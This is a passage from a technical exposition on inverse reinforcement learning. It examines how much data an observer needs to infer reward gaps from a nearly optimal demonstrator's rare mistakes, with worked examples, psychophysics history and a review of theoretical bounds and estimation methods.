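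How much an observer can learn from such comparisons depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that a ranking of all possible pieces of behavior never determines the overall scale of the reward. In some environments, it determines everything else except the rewards of impossible transitions. In others, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero rewards at zero leaves the ranking unchanged. For rankings of complete histories, they prove only that the scale and the shaping described above remain undetermined, and other changes may also preserve the ranking.

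If the person can also choose among gambles, error-free answers reveal the ratios between gaps. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0.5 for A, B and C, the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 1/3 and C otherwise. Observing that the preference switches at 1/3 is enough to infer that B's gap is two-thirds of C's.

Skalse and colleagues say noisy comparisons carry extra information because Boltzmann noise depends on differences in value, and they warn that many other kinds of noise don't have this property. For example, someone who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is, reveals only the order of the options. Gaussian and Cauchy noise also reveal the sizes of the differences, as Boltzmann noise does, provided that the observer knows the distribution.

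Comparisons have a practical advantage over demonstrations because the observer can choose the pairs. At τ = 0.1, a demonstrator choosing among A, B and C picks A about 22,000 times for every time it picks B, so its choices provide almost no evidence about how B compares with C. When asked to compare only B and C, the same demonstrator picks C about 0.7% of the time.

Several comparisons can also test the assumed noise distribution. Under Boltzmann noise, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Other distributions give a different relation. The test becomes hard at low temperatures because at τ = 0.1 the predicted odds of A against C are about 3.3 million to 1.

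### Equally often noticed differences

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure perception. In one early method, people had to find a difference they could just perceive. Cattell and Fullerton, in *The Psychophysics of Movement*, objected that this method had no objective criterion if people chose a difference they thought they could usually notice. Counting how often people notice a difference avoids this problem, and led to the rule that differences noticed equally often are equal.

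The psychologist L. L. Thurstone examined this rule in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), where he described it as "a psychological commonplace". Edward Thorndike had used it to build scales for the quality of handwriting and children's drawings. If judges prefer specimen B to A as often as they prefer C to B, the rule places B midway between A and C on the scale.

The rule holds whenever the probability of noticing a difference depends only on its size, in the same way for every pair, and rises steadily as the difference grows. Equal probabilities then imply equal differences, so nobody needs to know the distribution of the judges' errors. The observer of a Boltzmann demonstrator learns more, because the rule only identifies when two differences are equal and can't be used to convert a single probability into a size.

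A common version of the rule adds the exception "unless always or never noticed", which Thurstone's paper leaves out. The exception is necessary because, even if every judge prefers B to A and every judge prefers C to B, the first difference may be a hundred times the second. For the same reason, an observer of an optimal demonstrator can't compare the sizes of two reward gaps. With a few hundred judges, a difference can seem to be always noticed when it isn't. If judges have Boltzmann noise with τ = 0.1 and the difference is 1, fewer than one in 20,000 prefers the wrong option.

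A scale can still cover large differences if it includes intermediate specimens. At τ = 0.1, a difference of 1 can be divided into ten steps of 0.1, and judges notice each step about 73% of the time. An observer of demonstrations usually can't add intermediate actions.

Thurstone's own objection is that the rule is valid only if all specimens are equally hard to judge. When a specimen is harder to judge, the judges' opinions of it vary more. In one of his examples, the spread of opinions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 2.25 times as large for C as for A. Measured in units of A's spread, B lies 1 above A, and C lies 1.5 above B. The judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, although the second difference is one and a half times the first. Thurstone thinks the assumption of equal difficulty is probably true of weights that look alike, but not of English compositions.

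A model that gives a demonstrator a single temperature assumes that the demonstrator takes equal care in every state. If people take more care in some situations than in others, the temperature varies from state to state, and equally rare mistakes in two states can have very different gaps in value from the best action.

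## How much data it takes to measure a gap from rare choices

Suppose a demonstrator chooses n times between two actions, A and B, and A is better by a gap of Δ. The observer knows the temperature τ, counts how often the demonstrator takes each action and wants to work out Δ. With Boltzmann noise, the demonstrator takes A with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

and mistakenly takes B with probability 1 − p. An observer who knew p exactly could calculate Δ at any positive temperature. After n choices, the observer has only an estimate of p, and if mistakes are rare, the estimate of Δ depends on very few of those choices.

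### The error of an estimated gap

Solving the formula for Δ and inserting the observed counts gives the estimate

τ log(number of A choices / number of B choices).

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which means that no other gap makes the observed choices more probable. Its error again follows from the Fisher information. The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p)/τ, so the information per choice is

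p(1 − p)/τ².

For large n, the variance of the estimated gap is 1 divided by n times this information:

variance ≈ τ²/(n p(1 − p)).

At low temperatures, p is close to 1 and 1 − p is close to exp(−Δ/τ), so the variance is about τ² exp(Δ/τ)/n. The factor τ² shrinks as the temperature falls, but the exponential grows much faster. For a gap of 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| Temperature τ | Probability of a mistake | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 | Mistakes expected among them |
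|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 510 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 240 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 600 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 120 million | 0.25 |

As the last column shows, the information comes from the mistakes. If the observer sees m mistakes at a low temperature, the standard error is about τ/√m, however many correct choices there are. At τ = 0.2, four mistakes are enough for a standard error of 0.1, but the demonstrator takes about 600 choices to make them.

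The last two rows are too optimistic because the variance formula is a large-sample approximation, which fails when the observer can expect at most one mistake. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake, the observer needs about 66,000 choices at τ = 0.1 and 1.5 billion at τ = 0.05.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves a general version of this result. Logistic regression models the log odds of an event as a weighted sum of measured variables. The choice between A and B is a simple case, in which the event is a mistake and its log odds are −Δ/τ. Wang lets the event become rarer as the data grow, but slowly enough that the expected number of events goes to infinity. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, rather than the number of observations. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction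 with Rare Events Data* (2021) finds the same rate when the log odds are a nonlinear function of the variables.

Wang also shows that an analyst can discard most of the ordinary observations and, after correcting for this, lose almost no precision, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the rare events. Copying the rare events to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates worse.

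Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a guarantee for sequential problems with many states, but it applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations. In the choice between A and B, this minimum is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), or about exp(Δ/τ) at low temperatures. The guarantee therefore starts to apply at about the point where the observer can expect to see mistakes. They also prove a lower bound, which implies that no other estimator has an error that shrinks faster as n grows.

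### Why less noise doesn't always help

A less noisy demonstrator can reveal less about the reward, which may seem surprising because less noise usually means a clearer signal. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that perfectly rational behavior often isn't the most informative, though they had expected it to be. They prove that in a single choice between two actions, a Boltzmann demonstrator's exact policy can identify the true reward among any number of candidates, even when an optimal demonstrator's policy rules out none of them. This happens, for example, if the same action is better under every candidate but by a different amount under each.

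The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact policy, but Chan and colleagues also simulated observers with little data. They generated 20 random decision processes with 64 candidate rewards each and let the observer see up to 30 steps of behavior. With 30 steps, the observer inferred the reward better from a Boltzmann demonstrator at its best temperature, τ = 0.1, than from an optimal one. (Their Boltzmann demonstrator allows for its own later mistakes when it computes values.)

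An observer who only wants to know which action is better needs fewer choices when the demonstrator is less noisy. With a gap of 1, an observer who goes by the majority needs 23 choices at τ = 1 to be right 99% of the time, 7 at τ = 0.5, and one at τ = 0.2.

To measure the size of the gap, the observer has to see both actions. Lowering the temperature then has two opposite effects. The odds of a mistake depend more steeply on the gap, so each mistake pins the gap down more precisely, but there are fewer mistakes. The number of choices needed for a standard error of σ is

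n = (τ/σ)² × (2 + exp(Δ/τ) + exp(−Δ/τ)).

Let x = Δ/τ. For a fixed gap, n is smallest when

x tanh(x/2) = 2,

where tanh(x/2) is equal to 2p − 1, the difference between the probabilities of A and B. The solution is x ≈ 2.4. For a gap of 1, the best temperature is therefore about 0.42, at which the demonstrator makes a mistake about once in 12 choices and the observer needs about 230 choices for a standard error of 0.1.

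Above the best temperature, the number of choices needed grows fairly slowly as noise increases. When τ is much larger than the gap, the information per choice is close to 1/(4τ²), so doubling the temperature quadruples that number. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same quadratic rate when people compare options inattentively, and concludes that many inattentive answers can be much less useful than a smaller number of attentive ones.

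Below the best temperature, the number of choices needed grows exponentially. Measuring a gap of 1 takes about 1,200 choices at four times the best temperature and about 16,000 at a quarter of it.

An experimenter who could control the demonstrator's temperature still would not know which to pick, because the best temperature depends on the unknown gap. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, describe this as a general obstacle in planning experiments with yes-or-no outcomes. The experimenter can start from a guess, update the plan in stages as results come in, or average over a range of plausible gaps. Too little noise increases the data needed much more than too much noise does, so it is safer to guess that the gap is large and choose a higher temperature.

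The best error rate also depends on what else is unknown. Karvanen (2008), in *Approximate cost-efficient sequential designs for binary response models*, considers experiments in which physicists send current pulses through a superconducting junction and record whether a voltage appears. They must estimate both the position and the steepness of the curve that relates pulse height to the probability of a voltage. If the curve is logistic, the most informative plan uses the two pulse heights that produce a voltage with probabilities 0.176 and 0.824. The observer of A and B has only one unknown number to estimate, and learns most when the demonstrator takes A with probability 0.917.

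### A test that weakens as the gap grows

The equation for the best temperature also describes a flaw in the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error and treats a large ratio as evidence that the true value isn't zero. Hauck and Donner noticed in 1977 that this ratio can fall as the estimated effect grows. In *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, Yee (2020) calculates that when one group has even odds, the ratio starts to fall once the other group's log odds pass about 2.40, or odds of about 11 to 1.

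For an observer of 1,000 choices, the effect looks like this:

| Mistakes in 1,000 choices | Estimated gap divided by τ | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| 83 | 2.40 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 6.9 |

By this test, a demonstrator who takes A 999 times out of 1,000 provides no more evidence of a preference than one who takes it 610 times. Yee shows that the likelihood-ratio test avoids this absurd conclusion. That test compares how probable the choices are under the estimated gap and under a gap of zero. On the same scale as the Wald ratio, it gives about 7 for 390 mistakes and 37 for a single mistake. When mistakes are rare, there is little doubt that a gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

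### When varied choices help

The number of choices needed grows exponentially because the demonstrator faces the same gap every time. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (Hsu and Mazumdar, 2024) studies a problem in which less noise never makes learning harder. Restated as a choice problem, each pair of options differs in d features, and these differences vary randomly across pairs. The observer wants to learn only the relative importance of the features, so the weight vector has a fixed length of 1.

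To learn the weights to within an error of ε, the observer needs roughly this many choices, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Temperature | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| τ above 1 | dτ²/ε² |
| τ between ε and 1 | dτ/ε² |
| τ below ε | d/ε |

As the temperature falls, the number falls too, then levels off. Some of the random pairs are nearly tied, and even an optimal demonstrator's choice within such a pair narrows down the possible weights. An observer who sees only A and B, with a gap of 1, has no near-ties to learn from.

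### When no mistake appears

If the demonstrator takes A all n times, the probability of this record is

pⁿ = (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))⁻ⁿ.

If the demonstrator never chooses the worse action in the data, the likelihood rises toward 1 as the gap Δ grows and never reaches a maximum, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. A finite estimate requires an additional assumption.

Such records can occur in very large data sets. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) describes a simulation with a million observations and only two events. The simulation drew 1,000 samples of the same size from these data, with replacement, and 110 of them (11%) had no maximum-likelihood estimate. This is close to what we would expect, because a sample misses both events with probability exp(−2), about 14%.

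A record without mistakes still rules out small gaps, since a demonstrator with a small gap would almost certainly have made a mistake by then. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, gives the standard calculation. If an event doesn't occur in n trials, the observer can be 95% confident that its probability is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

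because a more probable event would have stayed absent less than 5% of the time. For large n this limit is about 3/n. Since the odds of a mistake are exp(−Δ/τ), it follows that, with 95% confidence,

Δ is at least about τ log(n/3).

There is no corresponding upper limit. Chang argues generally that a finite run of data can show that a probability is small but never that it is exactly zero. The calculation also assumes that the observer fixed n in advance. An observer who keeps watching until the record looks convincing needs a more cautious bound that holds whenever they stop.

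Suppose the gap is 1, τ = 0.1 and the observer sees 10,000 choices. The expected number of mistakes is 0.45, and the possible results are:

| Mistakes seen | Probability | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | infinite |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 0.85 |
| 3 or more | 1.1% | 0.81 or less |

The observer most often sees no mistakes and can conclude only that the gap is at least 0.81. A gap of 1.5 would produce such a record 99.7% of the time and a gap of 1,000 essentially always, so the observer can't tell them apart. A single mistake makes very large gaps implausible, and the usual 95% interval then runs from about 0.75 to 1.29.

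The largest finite estimate is τ log(n − 1), or 0.92, so every finite estimate is below the true gap of 1. The only other possible estimate is infinity. Averaging the estimates from many such experiments would not help, because the average is infinite.

If an optimal demonstrator always takes A, the gap is positive, or possibly zero if ties are allowed. When a nearly deterministic demonstrator happens to make no mistakes in n choices, the gap is probably at least τ log(n/3), where τ is the temperature. Neither observation puts an upper limit on the gap, and for a fixed n the second lower bound falls toward zero as τ does.

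### Which gaps n choices can measure

At low temperatures, the expected number of mistakes is about n exp(−Δ/τ). The observer can measure the gap if this number is large, which means that Δ must be well below

τ log n.

The transition is only a few multiples of τ wide. If the gap is 3τ below this line, the observer can expect about 20 mistakes and a standard error of about 0.22τ. If it is 3τ above, the chance of seeing any mistake is only 5%.

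| Temperature τ | 100 choices | 10,000 choices | 1 million choices | 1 billion choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2.76 | 4.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Each entry is τ log n. If the temperature is halved, the observer has to square the number of choices to keep τ log n the same, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

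With a million choices among A, B and C at τ = 0.1, the same line is at 1.38, between the gaps of 1 for B and 1.5 for C. The observer can expect to see B about 45 times, enough to estimate its gap with a standard error of about 0.015. C appears 0.3 times on average, so the observer most likely never sees it and can conclude only that its gap is at least about 1.27.

In an earlier calculation, the observer had a tolerance of exp(−k/τ) and could learn a gap only if k exceeded it. For rare mistakes, the number of choices, n, sets the tolerance. The observer can expect to see an action only if its probability is at least about 1/n, so k corresponds to τ log n.

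This describes what happens when n grows while τ falls to zero:

| Limit of τ log n | Gaps the observer can measure | What the observer learns about larger gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | They are positive |
| A positive number k | Those below k | They are at least k |
| Infinity | All | — |

When n = exp(k/τ), the standard error for a gap Δ below k is about τ exp((Δ − k)/(2τ)), which goes to zero as τ falls. For a gap above k, the probability of seeing any mistake goes to zero. For a gap of exactly k, the result depends on how fast τ log n approaches k.

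The observer may therefore fail to learn the gap even as the data grow without limit, if the demonstrator also becomes more deterministic. If n grows only as a power of 1/τ, then τ log n goes to zero, and any fixed gap eventually becomes too large to measure. With n = 1/τ¹⁰, for example, the observer can measure gaps up to about 0.46 from 10²⁰ choices at τ = 0.01, but only up to about 0.07 from 10³⁰ choices at τ = 0.001. In a sequential problem, n counts only visits to the state in question, which the demonstrator may rarely reach.

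## Rare actions and unvisited states in sequential problems

In a sequential problem, a demonstrator has to reach a state before it can make a mistake there. If it can reach that state only through earlier mistakes, their small probabilities multiply, and the observer may never see the state.

Suppose a driver on a main road comes to a junction, where they can stay on the road or turn off. Turning off leads to a second junction, where they can return to the main road or drive on to a third. At the third junction they turn left or right, and both ways lead back to the main road. Turning off at the first junction has reward −c₁, driving on at the second has reward −c₂, and turning right at the third has reward −c₃. All other actions have zero reward, and there is no discounting. c₁, c₂ and c₃ all equal 1, but the observer doesn't know this.

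A maximum-causal-entropy driver takes each of the four routes with probability proportional to exp(−total cost/τ). To see this, multiply the choice probabilities along a route. Each is exp((Q_soft − V_soft)/τ), and the soft values of the intermediate junctions cancel. At τ = 0.2 this gives:

| Route | Total cost | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 0.993 | 9,933 |
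| Back from the second junction | 1 | 0.0067 | 67 |
| Left at the third junction | 2 | 0.000045 | 0.45 |
| Right at the third junction | 3 | 0.0000003 | 0.003 |

The driver reaches the third junction about once in 22,000 trips. At τ = 0.1, the driver would reach it once in 485 million trips. A Boltzmann-rational driver behaves almost identically, because the entropy bonus at the later junctions is tiny.

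The observer can estimate each cost as τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the counts of two neighboring rows. According to the large-sample formula, reaching a standard error of 0.1 requires about 600 trips for c₁, 89,000 for c₂ and 13 million for c₃, although the three costs are equal. The largest gap that n choices can measure is still τ log n, but the limit now applies to the total cost of a route. With a million trips at τ = 0.2, the limit is about 2.8, which is enough to measure the second detour but not the right turn.

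### A loss function and its curvature

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this kind of problem in general. The demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps and maximizes reward plus entropy. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features,

r(s,a) = Σ θᵢ φᵢ(s,a),

and the observer wants to find the weights θ. In the driving example the weights are the three costs, and each feature is −1 for one costly action and 0 for everything else.

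To judge a candidate θ, the observer computes the loss

J⋆(θ) − (average reward of the observed trajectories under θ),

where J⋆(θ) is the most that any policy can achieve under θ, counting both reward and entropy bonus. The loss is small if the demonstrator did about as well as the candidate reward allows. Its slope is the difference between the feature totals that θ predicts and the average totals in the data, so at an unconstrained minimum the two agree.

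If data is unlimited and some candidate reward reproduces the demonstrator's behavior exactly, any other candidate's loss exceeds the minimum by τ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over the demonstrator's trajectories, of the log ratio of a trajectory's probability under the true behavior to its probability under the candidate. Two rewards that predict nearly the same trajectories therefore have nearly the same loss, even if the rewards are very different.

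How sharply the loss rises around its minimum depends on its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

H(θ) = (1/τ) Σ E[A_φ A_φᵀ],

where the sum runs over time steps. The vector A_φ(s,a) is the feature advantage. It lists how much more of each feature the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s than it can expect on average from s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that H is also τ times the Fisher information of a trajectory.

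In the simplest case, the demonstrator chooses between A and B and the gap is the only unknown. The feature is then 1 for A and 0 for B, and its advantage is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The squared advantages average p(1 − p) over the demonstrator's choices, so H = p(1 − p)/τ, which is τ times the information per choice found earlier.

### Identifiable but ill-conditioned

For any direction v in which the weights could change, the curvature is

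vᵀHv = (1/τ) Σ E[(v·A_φ)²].

The curvature along v is zero only if a change along v leaves the advantage of every action the demonstrator can take unchanged, which amounts to potential shaping in every state the demonstrator can reach. At a positive temperature, the demonstrator takes every available action with positive probability, so the states it can reach depend on the environment and not on θ or τ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions with zero curvature, called the kernel of H, are the same for every θ. Villin and colleagues' result about directions that no data can reveal has the same form, but this version also covers infinite state and action spaces.

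The kernel therefore never grows as the temperature falls. The eigenvalues outside it, which measure the curvature in the identifiable directions, can still come arbitrarily close to zero. Let v change the reward of a single suboptimal action, in one state and at one step, and let P be the probability that the demonstrator takes that action there. The sum in the formula cannot exceed the variance of the feature's total, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this variance is the sum plus a nonnegative term for random transitions. The feature's total is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its variance is at most P and

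vᵀHv ≤ P/τ.

P is at most a constant times exp(−Δ/τ). Part of v may lie in the kernel, but the kernel is fixed, so the remaining part has the same length at every temperature. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is therefore at most a constant times

exp(−Δ/τ)/τ.

The reward is identifiable but ill-conditioned. At every positive temperature, the loss curves upward in every direction except the shaping ones, but in some directions the curvature is exponentially small.

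In the driving example, the exponent contains the total cost of the rarest route:

| Temperature τ | Smallest eigenvalue of H | Trips for a standard error of 0.1 in c₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.0037 | 13,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000015 | 13 million |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 11 trillion |

The largest eigenvalue shrinks too, but more slowly. At τ = 0.2 it is about 22,000 times the smallest, and at τ = 0.1 about 485 million times.

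### Upper and lower bounds on the error

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error of an estimate θ̂ in the Hessian norm, whose square is

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ).

This norm gives little weight to errors in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the model is correct and the transitions are deterministic. With n trajectories, the squared error is then at most of order

τd/n

with high probability, provided that n is above a certain minimum.

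The matching lower bound holds even for an estimator that already knows the weights lie in an arbitrarily small region. For large enough n, there are weights in that region for which the squared error is at least a constant times τd/n, with probability at least one half. The constant in the proof is about 0.00014, so the bound establishes the rate but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many trajectories are needed.

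To get the ordinary squared error of the weights, divide by the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is about exp(−Δ/τ)/τ, the upper bound becomes

d τ² exp(Δ/τ)/n.

For a single gap, this is the familiar variance of an estimate from rare mistakes. H is then a scalar, so the lower bound can also be divided by it, and the exponential applies to every estimator.

The minimum number of trajectories grows exponentially in Δ/τ, as in the choice between A and B. Ignoring constants and the range of the features, it is d divided by the product of τ and the smallest eigenvalue, or about d exp(Δ/τ). In the driving example, exp(3/τ) is already 3.3 million at τ = 0.2.

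The minimum is necessary because the curvature depends on θ. Moving the weights by a distance x can change H by a factor of up to exp(Bx/τ), where B depends on the size of the features, so the curvature at the true weights is a good approximation only within a distance of about τ. The approximation becomes reliable only when n reaches exp(Δ/τ), where the squared error in the flattest direction, τ² exp(Δ/τ)/n, falls to τ². The proof of the lower bound relies on the same approximation, so its "large enough n" is also of order exp(Δ/τ).

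A second version of the upper bound holds for any number of trajectories, but its constants grow as the temperature falls. It also assumes a known limit on the size of the weights. With few trajectories, the estimated costs may be finite only because of that assumption.

### Learning the behavior without learning the reward

The same data can determine the demonstrator's behavior well. Near the true weights, the divergence between the true and predicted trajectories is proportional to the squared Hessian error divided by τ. The temperature cancels, so the divergence is of order d/n.

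For maximum-likelihood estimates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a bound that needs no minimum number of trajectories. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model is correct, this distance is at most of order

(d/n) log(e + Cn/(τd)),

where C depends on the sizes of the weights and features. Here the temperature appears only inside a logarithm, so halving it adds at most (d/n) log 2.

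Two drivers both have τ = 0.2. For the first, all three costs are 1. For the second, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 and c₃ = −1, so turning right at the third junction is better than turning left. This swaps the total costs of the last two routes, 2 and 3, and changes no other route's cost. The total variation distance between the two drivers' trips is about 0.000045. An observer of 10,000 trips has a 64% chance of never seeing the driver reach the third junction. The observer can predict the next trip almost perfectly without knowing which turn the driver prefers there.

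### When chance adds to the features

Random transitions can make the problem much harder for an estimator that matches feature totals. Suppose the demonstrator gets one point for choosing A and none for choosing B, then gets an extra point with probability 1/2 regardless of its choice. The observer knows these rules and must estimate the value of a point, which is 1.

The loss depends on the data only through the average number of points, so the luck of the second point obscures the rare choices of B. For large n, the variance of the estimated value is

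τ² (p(1 − p) + ¼) / (n p²(1 − p)²),

or about τ² exp(2Δ/τ)/(4n) at low temperatures. The exponent is twice as large as before. At τ = 0.2, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 23,000 trajectories, compared with 600 for an observer who counts only the choices. At τ = 0.1 it takes about 120 million, compared with 22,000.

This effect increases the "effective dimension" in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound. The effective dimension is τd when transitions are deterministic, and random transitions add a term that contains the inverse of H.

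Maximum likelihood avoids the extra term because it uses the probabilities of the choices themselves. The two methods are equivalent when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the maximum likelihood loss may not be convex, which can make it hard to compute the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example, a two-step process in which the average of two rewards fits a trajectory worse than either reward does. They leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute when transitions are random.

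### Observing trajectories instead of the policy

A policy specifies what the demonstrator would do in every state, but trajectories show only what it does in the states it reaches. Skalse and colleagues call a state reachable if it appears in some possible trajectory from an initial state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and arbitrary changes to rewards in states the demonstrator can never reach. In a finite process, an observer who knows only this distribution therefore can't determine any of the |A| rewards in an unreachable state, whereas knowing the policy leaves one free number per state. If every state is reachable, exact trajectory probabilities are as informative as the policy at any positive temperature.

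At zero temperature they can be much less informative. An optimal driver with costs of 1 never leaves the main road. If ties are ruled out, the trips show only that every detour has a positive total cost:

c₁ > 0, c₁ + c₂ > 0 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ > 0.

An observer who also knew what the driver would do at the other two junctions could conclude that each cost is positive, but the trips alone are also consistent with costs of 1, 2 and −1. The sudden expansion in the set of compatible rewards at zero temperature is therefore larger when the observer has only trajectories.

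A nearly optimal driver creates the same problem in a finite sample if the driver never reaches the third junction, because the observer then knows nothing about the choice there. If roadworks happen to divert the driver to that junction on 1% of trips, the observer soon learns which turn the driver prefers, but can measure c₃ only if the driver sometimes turns right there. An observer who can choose the starting point or change the environment doesn't have to wait for a diversion.

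Some earlier guarantees for recovering rewards assume that the demonstrator visits every state often enough, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour emphasize that theirs do not. Poor coverage still weakens the guarantee on ordinary reward error, because converting the Hessian norm into that error depends on the smallest eigenvalue of H.

### Guarantees from one long trajectory

Belomestny and colleagues analyze a different procedure. The observer sees N consecutive steps of a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, fits a policy π̂ by maximum likelihood and takes τ log π̂(a|s) as a first estimate of the reward. The observer then adds the shaping term that minimizes the average squared reward, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it.

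The error bound uses the same weights, so errors in the rewards of rare actions add little to it. In the choice between A and B with a gap of 1 and τ = 0.1, an error of 10 in the reward of B adds only about 0.0045 to the weighted squared error. To bound the ordinary squared error for B, the observer has to divide by B's probability, which reintroduces the factor exp(Δ/τ).

The analysis also requires every policy the observer considers to take every action with probability at least α > 0. The observer therefore cannot infer a gap larger than τ log(1/α). For example, with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, no estimated gap can exceed 0.69.

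In the version for smooth value functions and neural networks, Belomestny and colleagues derive the minimum from a bound Γ on the difference between the best and worst soft Q-values in any state:

α = 1/(1 + (|A| − 1) exp(Γ/τ)).

The observer has to know Γ in advance to choose these policies. If the data contain no mistakes, any upper limit on a gap comes from this assumption.

With this α, log(1/α) is about Γ/τ at low temperatures. Substituting it into the general bound gives a weighted squared error of order

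Γ² D (Γ/τ + log N) M/N,

plus a term for how poorly the best available policy fits. D measures the complexity of the set of policies, and M is the mixing time, discussed below. Apart from M, the bound grows only in proportion to 1/τ, because its weights remove the exponential.

According to the more specific theorem for neural networks, the bound shrinks as the temperature τ falls, and its hidden constants do not depend on τ. But the proof treats τ as fixed and drops powers of Γ/τ. The theorem's power of log N can absorb them only if N is at least about exp(Γ/τ), which is roughly how many visits the observer needs to see an action with a gap of Γ.

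The mixing time can also grow exponentially in 1/τ. It is the number of steps in which the demonstrator's distance from its long-run visit frequencies shrinks at least fourfold, and Belomestny and colleagues assume that it is finite from every starting point. For example, suppose a demonstrator with two states earns 1 for staying in either and 0 for switching. Switching has a gap of 1, so it is rare, and the mixing time is about 0.69 exp(1/τ), or about 100 steps at τ = 0.2 and 15,000 at τ = 0.1. The bound depends on M/N, so the observer needs a correspondingly longer record.

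Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but its hard cases are demonstrators who choose almost at random. The gaps are at most τ, so every action has a probability of at least 1/(e|A|). The proof assumes that the demonstrator can move from any state to the neighborhood of any other in a single step, with a density above a fixed minimum. The lower bound therefore does not cover rare actions or states that are hard to reach.

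All these results assume that the observer can compute the shaping term exactly. If the transition probabilities are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the term with p basis functions and a second, independent trajectory. One constant in their error bound contains the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that weights the basis functions by the action probabilities. If some action has a gap of about Δ in every state, this eigenvalue is at most of order exp(−Δ/τ), so the constant grows at least as fast as exp(4Δ/τ). For Δ = 1, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸ at τ = 0.2 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at τ = 0.1. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful at these temperatures.

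## What estimation methods return when rare actions are missing or accidental

When a demonstrator has chosen A every time, the likelihood has no finite maximum, so the reward gap a program infers depends on a setting in the program or on an assumption about the reward. Common methods produce gaps from 0.69 to 2 from the same 10,000 choices of A over B at τ = 0.1.

### Clipping small probabilities

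Many methods first estimate the policy and then take logarithms. If B never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests clipping, which means raising any estimated probability below a threshold c to c. Lazzati and Metelli build the same step into their algorithms for noisy demonstrators. The reported gap is then

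τ log(1/c).

At τ = 0.1 this is 0.69 for c = 0.001 and 1.38 for c = 0.000001, regardless of how many choices the observer has seen. The result can contradict the data. After 10,000 choices without a mistake, the observer can be 95% confident that the gap is at least 0.81, but c = 0.001 still gives 0.69. Clipping also discards rare mistakes that did occur. A single B in 10,000 choices implies a gap of 0.92, but c = 0.001 again gives 0.69 because B's frequency is below the threshold.

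Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee of an accurate estimate holds only if c is no larger than the smallest true action probability, and it requires a number of trajectories proportional to 1/c. For a gap of 1 at τ = 0.1, c can be at most 0.000045. Their bound for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator requires about 97 million choices to estimate the gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The large-sample formula gives about 340,000, so the bound is very conservative. An observer who has seen no mistakes also doesn't know how small c needs to be.

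The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* contains a factor 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on every true and estimated action probability. In the same example, this factor is at least 148. According to the paper, this part of the error can be large for nearly deterministic policies.

In a sequential problem, the threshold can also distort the inferred rewards in states where the observer has plenty of data. The method fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state to remove the free number there. Suppose action X leads to a choice between A and B, action Y ends the process, and the demonstrator takes X and Y equally often but never takes B. If the observer assumes that the rewards in each state average zero, A's inferred reward is half the gap between A and B. A smaller threshold c widens this gap and makes the state after X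 look more valuable, so X's inferred reward must be lower. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, it is 0.31 below Y's for c = 0.001 and 0.62 below for c = 0.000001.

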